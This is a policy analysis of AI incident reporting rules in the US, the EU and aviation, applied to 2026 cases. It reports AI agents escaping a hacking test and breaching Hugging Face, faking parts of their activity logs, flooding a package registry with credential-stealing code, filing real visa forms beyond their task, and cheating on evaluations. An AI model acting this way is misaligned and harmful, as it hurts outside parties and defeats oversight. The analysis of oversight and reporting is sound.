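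The word "only" could let a developer avoid reporting some events under (F), though. Suppose the developer's firewall slows an agent down and an outside company then blocks it. The developer could argue that (F) does not apply because its own control played a part. (A) would often cover the event anyway, because it includes failed attempts to gain unauthorized access, such as the agent's attempt to get past the firewall.

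SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no near-miss category, and the EU definition does not mention near misses. The Institute for Law & AI wants the European Commission to clarify that near misses count when they indicate a material increase in systemic risk. Researchers have generally used broader definitions than legislators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts harmful events and near misses as incidents, but acknowledges that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

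### Training, testing and internal use

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests or inside the developer's own operations, so whether a reporting rule covers these settings matters at least as much as the level of harm it requires. The federal guidance explicitly covers actions during an agent's "development, evaluation, or use".

Legislators have a good reason to exclude some test results from reporting requirements. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. If they had to report it to the government every time they succeeded, officials would receive many reports of expected events, and developers might test less.

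The House bill therefore exempts some behaviour from category (A), but only when three conditions all hold. The behaviour must have been "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", the model must not be in production deployment, and the behaviour must be "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". The last condition is hard to apply because predicting what a model will do after release is much of the purpose of testing. The exemption covers only (A), so a hacking test that revealed a dangerous capability could still be reportable under (C).

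SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a similar exemption, but it applies only to the category on deception. Neither law otherwise excludes models in testing or internal use, and the report forms in both states include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send the state periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Institute for Law & AI sees a weakness in this requirement because a company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

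### Two cases put to the test

The Hugging Face breach is a control incident under the federal guidance. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack a real company.

The breach would probably also be reportable under the House bill if the Secretary had designated the models, because the agents got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access, both of which (A) names. OpenAI's case for the exemption looks weak. It could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit unauthorised access, and might add that the models attacked infrastructure far less often when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But the test was meant to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not an escape, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was released publicly on 9 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI's argument succeeded, (C) would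 remain a ground for reporting.

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

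KQED's reading is too strong, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Arnold and Llerena instead examined each element of the deception category and found doubt about all of them. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered it arguable that the event fell outside the excluded kind of test. They thought the hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and cost little.

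The evidence on deception has become stronger since Snow's statement and Arnold and Llerena's analysis. METR published its report on the incident in late August. According to Mission Local, the report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the breach demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could answer either way, so the state's answer is defensible, but the statute does not require it.

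The same question would arise under the RAISE Act, which was not yet in effect. A literal reading of the EU Act would exclude the breach because it damaged nothing physical, but the Commission's guidelines would probably include it. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach but did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages attempted to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the unclear definition may partly explain why OpenAI reported one incident and not the other.

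Hoefer recounts that Anthropic's model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real form after the practice version failed to load, and that the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. Filing real government forms went beyond the assigned task, so this was probably a control incident, unless 20 incomplete forms are too minor to be "significant".

Reporting under the House bill depends on whether the model circumvented a safeguard or undermined its operators' control. The model used a public website in the ordinary way, which suggests it did neither, but one could argue that the practice form was itself the safeguard. SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly do not apply, because nobody was injured and nothing on record suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. The event also does not fit any of the four EU harms or count as a cybersecurity breach.

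| Definition | Status | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal guidance: control incident | Voluntary | Yes | Probably yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in the House | Probably yes, if the models were designated | Uncertain |
| California SB 53 | In effect | Uncertain; state officials say no | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Uncertain; same wording as California | No |
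| EU serious incident | In effect | Uncertain; OpenAI reported it | Probably no |

The only clear "yes" in the table comes from a non-binding document. None of the binding laws would have required Anthropic to report the visa applications, even though those applications helped prompt the White House to demand immediate disclosure of incidents.

California may soon change its definition of a critical safety incident. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). According to the Institute for Law & AI, his Executive Order N-9-26 calls for a new definition that would cover loss of control like that in the Hugging Face case. The state set out further steps on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety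 framework is getting even stronger*). In early December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI regulations faster.

OpenAI supports a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### How broad should the duty be?

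In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara argues for a broad reporting duty that would cover near misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara infers that the reporting laws that already existed in several places have important gaps, because the public learned of the recent incidents by other routes.

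Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to high thresholds. If companies report only mass deaths or enormous damage, officials learn little they would not have heard on the news. A reporting law is useful for the events that governments would otherwise miss, which are mostly those that did limited harm or none. This objection seems right. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds when the state passed it, so the law was in effect written for incidents that had not happened yet.

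Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, warns in the institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping requirements would burden both developers and deployers and could "just ultimately not produce information that's all that useful". Thierer would prefer to concentrate on "critical incidents involving very specific capabilities".

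Thierer gave this warning before the summer's incidents, but it still applies. Anthropic's automated search of its transcripts raised millions of flags, but closer review found nothing else as serious as the intrusions already known. A rule that treated every flag as a near miss would make the few reports worth reading hard to find.

Category (A) of the House bill has a milder form of this problem. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Some of that cheating surely amounts to deceiving evaluators, and the exemption would not apply because a test of coding ability is not designed to elicit deception. Read literally, the bill could require a company to report behaviour that its staff see every week. The bill instructs the Secretary to avoid undue burden and ambiguity, so the Commerce Department could narrow the category in its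 rules, though it would have to do so carefully.

However, Thierer's preferred approach has been partly tried in SB 53, which concentrates on critical incidents. By the state's own account, the law did not cover the most serious incident publicly known at the time of the hearing. No US jurisdiction has tried a broad reporting duty on frontier developers, so the claim that one would yield mostly useless reports remains a prediction. That prediction also depends on how much work each report takes. A developer could quickly write a paragraph about an unusual escape, but requiring a full causal analysis of every failed login attempt would be absurd.

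The Institute for Law & AI proposes a sensible way to widen the reporting duty without requiring developers to report everything. It recommends that California list events a developer can observe, including a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model. Developers would have to report these events whether or not harm followed. They would not have to decide whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a question their lawyers might not settle before the reporting deadline.

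The institute would go further and require developers to report near misses, as well as other incidents they consider materially important to public safety, public health or national security. It would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting them by not looking for them. It would apply the duty to frontier developers instead of frontier models, so that incidents involving a developer's smaller or unfinished models would also be covered.

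*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that rules of this kind are misdirected because a computing threshold cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on how independently they act, where people deploy them and what tools they have. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap because their developers cannot see what happens to them. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the company that trained the underlying model might not find out until the press reported it.

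Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. Parts of their description of the RAISE Act match an earlier version of the bill, but their criticism also applies to the final text, which defines a frontier model by computing power.

They are right about the gap. By their account, developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Requiring everyone who uses one to report incidents would be expensive for the many small firms without security staff, and it would make Thierer's worry about useless reports much more convincing. Frontier developers are few, keep detailed records and run the most capable models before anyone else. That makes them the natural place to start a mandatory system, provided that deployers and the public can also report what they see.

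### Tiers, and the trouble at the boundary

One common answer to the dispute is tiering, in which companies must report severe events and can choose to report lesser ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from citizens, because each has limits on its own. Its review of other sectors found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A mandatory tier makes the data on severe events more complete, and a voluntary tier lets companies report events that legislators did not foresee.

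The United States has already drifted into a rough version of this. State law requires reports of catastrophes, while federal guidance encourages reports of all other incidents. This is a problem because nearly all the incidents of 2026 fall into the second category, where reporting is voluntary.

Lowering the threshold for mandatory reporting would help, but any threshold creates two difficulties. First, a developer has to classify an event early, when it knows least about it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the purpose of a report is to find out how dangerous an event was, so the law should not require the developer to know this before reporting. Second, the developer has an incentive to put a borderline event in the voluntary tier, where there is no penalty for not reporting it.

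OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach shows why the lower tier matters. When its staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, nobody outside the company had been harmed, so a two-tier system with a harm threshold would have made a report optional. A report might not have prevented the breach, because the agents were back on the internet three days later, leaving the recipient very little time to react. But this seemingly minor event contained most of the information that mattered.

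Arnold and Llerena suggest a better division, with broad categories for reports that require little and narrow ones for more onerous disclosures. A developer could then send a brief notice of any listed event and provide a full account only after a severe one or when officials ask. Less urgent matters could go into periodic, aggregated reports. A developer that misjudged severity would at least have told the government that something happened, and officials could correct the classification. Developers would still have some discretion over the periodic reports, so the law would also have to specify the minimum they contain.

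## Who receives reports, how quickly, and under how many rules

A short early notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and in 2026 developers often had no obvious place to send one. OpenAI emailed news of the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tip-offs. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October and separately told the Super Intelligence Force that the activity had ceased. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. No federal law clearly required Google to tell anyone sooner.

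### What "uniform" would mean

A uniform system would have one form, one recipient, one set of deadlines, and a rule for passing reports between agencies.

California's SB 53 requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use of a model. The U.S. House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act has a longer list, which covers what happened, when the developer discovered it, any suspected attacker or failed safeguard, and the implications for national security or public safety.

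California's list has no discovery date, and the House list has no separate line for the date of the incident. An official needs both dates to see how long the developer took to notice the incident, which was the longest delay in most of the 2026 cases. A common form should include both, and the date the developer told the affected party.

With one recipient, a developer has done its duty once a named office has the report. The federal government's voluntary arrangements involve at least four possible recipients. The October guide by NIST, NSA and CISA tells developers to "Notify Government", and Hoefer describes channels to all three agencies. The Force is building a separate process.

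Deadlines need a common starting point as well as a common length. If a deadline starts when a developer "reasonably believes" an incident happened, it can pass while the developer is still confirming the incident.

Without a rule for sharing reports, a single recipient can become a bottleneck. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) offers a model, because it requires a federal agency that receives a company's cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce "may share" reports with other agencies but doesn't have to, so the agency whose website an AI agent had misused might never hear about it. The bill also doesn't require anyone to warn the victim.

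### The deadlines side by side

Fischer and Presta list the state deadlines and the EU's general standard. The EU's code of practice adds fixed deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

| Rule | Status | Deadlines | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In effect | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
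| New York RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In effect; code voluntary | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, then regular updates and a final report | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
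| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Bill in the House | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing; supplements as facts emerge | Secretary of Commerce, who informs ten congressional leaders |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the House | "Timely", in its sponsor's words | An under secretary of commerce; state attorneys general who opt in |

Among the 2026 cases, such deadlines could have mattered most in the Medicare breach. If the breach had qualified, a seven-day rule would have required a report by 19 August and a 72-hour rule by 15 August, weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Under the House bill, however, the report would have gone to the US government, and Australia would have depended on US officials to pass it on.

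Companies reasonably object to very short deadlines because early accounts are often wrong. The House bill addresses this fairly well, since a developer reports only what it knows at the time and supplements the report later. With that allowance, seven days looks generous for a first notice of a few lines. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, which seems workable if officials accept incomplete reports and don't treat later corrections as evidence of bad faith.

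The recipient's powers also matter. According to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A US task force without statutory authority has to rely on persuasion or on threats about other matters. The House bill would give the Secretary of Commerce stronger powers, including subpoenas and civil penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

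The same bill requires the Secretary to inform the leaders of both parties in each chamber of Congress and six committee chairs within 48 hours of a report that involves an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It also sets a 30-day limit for notifying them of reports "submitted under paragraph (2)". Read literally, that covers only the supplements, so an ordinary first report might never reach Congress. This looks like a drafting error that a committee could fix in one line.

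### One incident, day by day

Suppose that in March 2027 a large American developer is testing an agent. The underlying model is on sale in New York, Illinois and the EU, and the developer has signed the EU code. The agent leaves its test environment, breaks into the computers of a Chicago hospital and deletes treatment schedules. One patient is treated late and suffers a serious injury. On a Monday morning the developer works out that its agent was responsible, while other patients are still at risk.

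Suppose also that CIRCIA's final rule covers the hospital and that Congress has passed both House bills as they stand.

- **Monday (day 0).** The Force's October statement calls for immediate disclosure. Nobody has made clear which office should receive it.
- **Tuesday (day 1).** California's 24-hour limit expires. The developer must have told a suitable authority, perhaps the police. It also owes Commerce an expedited report, on whatever timetable the Secretary has set.
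- **Thursday (day 3).** Reports are due in New York and Illinois. The hospital owes CISA its own report, but its 72 hours began when it reasonably believed that an attack had occurred, which may have been days before the developer knew anything.
- **Saturday (day 5).** The EU code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach expires, if the escape counts as one.
- **The next Monday (day 7).** The AI Incident Reporting Act's outer limit expires. Commerce must inform the ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving the report. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to an under secretary in the same department, and any state attorney general who has opted in receives it too.
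- **Tuesday of the third week (day 15).** California's Office of Emergency Services must have its report. The EU code's limit for serious harm to a person's health also expires, if the developer has not already reported.
- **The following months.** The developer sends the EU an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Commerce receives supplements whenever important new facts emerge.

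The developer has now reported to seven recipients on at least five deadlines. That count treats the two House bills separately, though Congress would presumably merge them before passing them. Without either bill, there would still be five recipients. A developer listed on a stock exchange might also have to make a public filing, since the Securities and Exchange Commission gives companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material.

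Scattering the evidence among agencies is probably a more serious problem than the paperwork. A company that trains frontier models has the resources to fill in seven forms, although the engineers who understand the incident may have to help write them while they are still containing it. CISA has the hospital's account of an attack by an unknown intruder, and Commerce has the developer's account of an agent that escaped, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence in July. Unless some official has a duty to compare the files, the government could receive all seven reports and still not realize that the two accounts describe the same incident.

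If no patient is hurt, most of these duties don't apply, because the event no longer fits most of the legal definitions. The binding rules therefore overlap on rare disasters but barely cover the kind of incident that happened in 2026.

### What happened in cybersecurity

American companies face overlapping rules for reporting cyber incidents because each agency writes its own. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements, administered by 22 agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, heard in 2026 that the problem persists. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, participants in the office's latest panel on the subject said that a utility could owe several federal agencies reports on a single incident, "each with its own clock and definition".

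CIRCIA was supposed to improve matters. Congress passed it in 2022, after the SolarWinds hack of government agencies and the attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline showed how much officials depended on companies to report attacks. The law would require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

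More than four years later, those duties had still not begun. In April 2024, CISA published a proposed rule that it estimated would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less work and a closer fit with other federal rules (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CISA then missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security disrupted its schedule further (SC Media, 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*). The final rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and on 10 November the official register still listed it as pending. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA (Mascellino, 2026).

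CIRCIA includes a sensible exception to reduce duplicate reporting. A company does not have to report twice if it already sends another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable and that agency has an agreement with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody can judge the result until the rule is published and the agencies have signed their agreements.

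So far, harmonisation has mainly produced templates. The 2023 Homeland Security report recommended a model definition, timetable and form. Seventy-two hours has become a common deadline, and it will soon apply to federal contractors who handle sensitive information (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). But a shared deadline doesn't reduce the number of reports, and the contractor rule adds another reporting duty.

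Reporting rules should be easier to settle for AI than for cybersecurity. Only a few American jurisdictions have written reporting laws for frontier developers, and three of them already share a definition, so agreeing on one form now would be far easier than reconciling 45 later. A rule for AI would also cover far fewer companies than CIRCIA, which should make it quicker to write and less contentious.

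Still, the House bill's timetable looks optimistic. Commerce would have 180 days to decide whom the bill covers, whereas CIRCIA allowed about three and a half years for its rule and the government missed that deadline. If Commerce were late, no company would have to report anything. Congress could avoid this by writing a default threshold into the law and letting the Secretary adjust it. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this, with a starting threshold of 10^26 operations that officials can change by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

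### Choosing a host

The body that receives reports must be able to take urgent ones at any hour, keep them secure, understand the incidents they describe and warn others. It also needs legal authority, and companies must trust it to treat them equally. No existing body meets all these requirements.

Both House bills choose the Commerce Department to receive reports. Its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of NIST, co-wrote the October guide and tests models before release, so its staff should be able to tell an unusual failure from a routine one. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has staff reporting to the White House. The last point is the most troubling for a reporting system, because developers would send accounts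 of their worst mistakes to people who work closely with a White House that also decides which companies it favours.

NIST has also traditionally written voluntary standards with industry, and giving it the power to issue subpoenas and fines could damage the cooperation that makes it useful. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by relying on an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules, evaluate incident reports and license outside auditors. That official could build expertise, but would also judge reports about failures missed by auditors the official had licensed.

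CISA already has much of what it needs to receive reports. Companies can report through its web portal, and existing law can protect what they submit from disclosure. In November it introduced a more detailed form, which records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and describes the activity in terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The form would suit an incident in which an agent hacks into a hospital, but not one in which an agent files visa applications through a public web page, because there is no attacker to describe.

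CISA may also lack the capacity to handle AI reports. In September it had hundreds of critical vacancies, though it was close to filling them (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). It would also take on AI reports just as CIRCIA begins. One good intake system could serve both programs and spread the cost, or the combined reports could overwhelm it.

The administration has so far preferred a defence-led process, though Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary in charge, was still developing it in mid-November, as Emergent describes. Defence and intelligence agencies can handle classified material, and the NSA has strong technical staff, so they are an obvious choice to receive reports of stolen model weights or a foreign attack.

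They are a worse choice for general reports. Most of the 2026 incidents involved civilian bodies, such as a police department and a health agency, and the Pentagon is an important customer of the companies that would report. Michael's threat of export controls may produce reports, but those reports are unlikely to be candid.

Secrecy has already caused practical problems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House planned to keep its framework for overseeing advanced models secret, and that the few companies involved were "essentially relying on memory" to know what it contained. Those companies can't comply reliably with rules they aren't allowed to keep a copy of. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

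The Pentagon may get a separate reporting programme for AI that it buys or runs. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a House subcommittee's draft for the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. The Secretary of Defense would appoint an official to track and help correct AI incidents and weaknesses. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could report through a protected channel. The draft covers events that "could foreseeably cause unintended harm", so near misses would count.

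This is a sensible programme for one department, and it would collect reports from people who use AI systems as well as those who build them. Wiley's lawyers worry that such broad definitions could make contractors hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon. A frontier developer that sells to the military could also have one more recipient to report to, unless the department accepts copies of reports made elsewhere.

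The Federation of American Scientists and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two policy groups in Washington, have proposed a new hub instead. A hub with no contracts to award or standards to promote might more easily win the trust of companies and victims, and it could design its reporting form around AI from the start. But Congress would have to create, fund and staff it, and the experience with CIRCIA suggests that this would take years.

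The hub idea becomes more practical if different agencies receive and analyse the reports. CISA could receive them through its existing portal, with an added AI form, and automatically forward every report to Commerce's specialists. Reports involving weapons, theft or foreign states would also go to intelligence agencies. The developer would use one reporting address, whatever happened to the report afterwards. This is probably the quickest option, and a hub created later could take over the same address. It would still need a law making reporting compulsory, and it would not settle who investigates serious cases.

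Cairncross speaks for the White House on CIRCIA and, Stan reports, runs the Force's working group on the accord with Clayton. Cairncross is therefore well placed to join the two efforts, which could otherwise leave the government with separate portals for cyber incidents and AI incidents.

### Where the federal bills stand

At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no federal statute clearly required reports of such breakouts. Neither House bill had become law by then.

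Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. He presented it as compatible with rapid AI development, saying the government should have "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS. The bill deals only with reporting and provides no money for the work, so Commerce would need funds from elsewhere.

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Restrepo counts six sponsors, three from each party, with four on Energy and Commerce, which gives the bill a better start than most. It is also far more ambitious than Moran's bill, because it covers published safety frameworks and licensed auditors as well as incident reports.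 The wider scope could help incident reporting pass as part of a larger deal, or delay it while Congress argues over the other provisions.

The Pentagon programme was in the draft the subcommittee released on 27 May, before a full committee session on 4 June. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so the bill is the most likely route to a federal AI reporting duty, though lawmakers often remove provisions from early drafts.

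The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The case for it is strongest for reporting. The hypothetical hospital incident required separate reports to three states about the same agent, and other states could add their own rules. Frontier models are used across state lines as soon as a company releases them. A state office may have no one who can interpret the logs or handle secrets about weapons, while a federal office could compare incidents across the industry.

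The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make a similar argument. In their summary, they promise uniform national standards, including for incident reporting, to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte also argues that developers need "clear rules of the road".

The main objection is that developers could spend years with no binding American duty to report even a disaster if Congress cancels state duties on the day it passes a law and the federal rule then takes as long as CIRCIA's. Moran's bill shows how easily this could happen, because its reporting duty begins only after the Secretary has named the companies. States have also acted faster than Congress.

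Fischer and Presta find that no breakout has clearly met the states' shared definition, so supporters of preemption can fairly reply that cancelling the present reporting duties would prevent few reports. But it would also stop California from fixing the definition and ease the pressure on Congress to write a federal rule that works.

Moran's bill has no general preemption clause. It would override state law on narrower points, such as whether a state can release a report under its public records law or use one against the developer. States could keep their own deadlines, so the bill alone would add a recipient without removing any. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in for state attorneys general suggests an alternative in which developers report once and states still learn what happened. That approach would work better with strict security rules, since dozens of offices could end up holding details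 of weaknesses useful to attackers.

SB 53 already contains a compromise. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers can then meet SB 53's reporting duty by following the federal standard, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. A binding federal rule could qualify, but the voluntary October guide would have trouble qualifying because it sets no comparable duty.

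Developers might dislike leaving each state to decide what counts as equivalent. Congress could set the test itself and provide that state reporting duties lapse only once a federal rule covering at least the same events is in force and a working office can receive the reports. Companies would have to file several forms for a while longer, but that is a modest burden for a handful of very large firms and seems better than risking a gap of unknown length in which nobody has to report.

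## Legal protection for those who report

A common form and a single address would establish where a developer sends its report, but not how candid the report is. The most useful passage in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach may be the admission that on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test after an alert. Another developer can use that admission to change what it tells its own on-call staff, but a victim's lawyer can also use it as evidence that OpenAI had a warning and continued the test, which is the conflict that Hoefer describes.

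A company worried about this can file a report that is accurate but nearly useless. For example, it can write only that an agent exceeded its permissions, staff contained it and controls have since improved. A fine for failing to report would not apply, because the company did report.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer warned that incident reporting could lead to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to succeed. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database of AI incidents, argued that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because a company that took part, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements would have documents to show that it acted reasonably. Her argument holds for a company that fixed the problem, but company lawyers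 will probably think first of the risk that a second report of the same failure would show that the company had not acted reasonably.

Lawmakers can protect a company that reports an incident by limiting how the report is used or by waiving penalties. A limit on use keeps the report out of court or away from enforcement officials, so anyone who wants to punish the company must prove the case from other evidence. A penalty waiver goes further by sparing the company some of the punishment for what it did. People use "safe harbour" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

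### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

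The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to send admissions of error to the agency that licenses and fines them, so within months the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and still works in much the same way:

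1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report. They look for urgent hazards and separate out accidents and crimes.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to fill in gaps.
4. NASA removes the strip, stamps it with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no record of the name. Staff also delete or blur other details that could identify someone, such as the exact date.
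5. NASA warns whoever can fix the hazard, and puts many of the de-identified reports in a public database.

TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* points to this way of routing reports and removing identifying details as a lesson for AI agents. The order of the steps also matters, because NASA knows the reporter's name long enough to phone with questions. Reports are therefore confidential at first and anonymous only afterwards. A scheme that accepted only anonymous reports would have no way to make that call.

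The legal protection has two parts. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Separately, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for a person who broke a rule and meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to hold a licence.
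- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA can still record that the person broke the rule. The waiver removes the penalty but does not erase the violation.

Under the ten-day condition, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude often has to decide whether to report it without knowing whether the FAA noticed. Filing takes a few minutes and can protect the pilot from a penalty if it did, so pilots report many events that the FAA would never have found. In exchange, the government gives up penalties, most of which it would not have imposed anyway.

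The exclusions keep people from using the system to hide a crash or a crime. NASA sends accident reports, with the reporter's identity, to accident investigators and the FAA, so reporting an accident to NASA gives the reporter no protection. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA.

When a report describes a hazard such as a confusing taxiway sign, NASA alerts the airport or the FAA. The recipient then decides what to do, because NASA cannot order a repair. NASA has issued thousands of these alerts, and it reprints instructive reports in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*.

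NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, recently about 100,000 a year. NASA warns that these numbers can't show how often incidents happen. People choose whether to report, NASA does not verify most accounts, and a rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots want the legal protection that comes with reporting. In the early 2000s NASA ran a separate telephone survey of pilots because the voluntary reports could not produce reliable rates.

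An AI incident reporting system could do better on this point. Developers keep records of what their agents do, so a report could state how many runs the company searched to find the event, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its fourth intrusion. A rate based on that number would still depend on how well the search detected such events.

### Programmes for airlines and their staff

Many airlines run their own Aviation Safety Action Program under an agreement with the FAA and, usually, a union. An employee reports a safety problem to the airline, and a committee with a member from each party decides how to respond. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA forgoes its usual penalties and the airline agrees not to discipline the employee over it, though the employee may need more training. Committees reject reports that involve crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional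 disregard for safety.

An airline can correct its own training within days, because it knows who reported and can interview them. NASA can't do that, but it can compare events across the whole industry. The airline programmes also depend more on trust between employer and staff. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed for a time in 2008 after the airline and the union disagreed over discipline.

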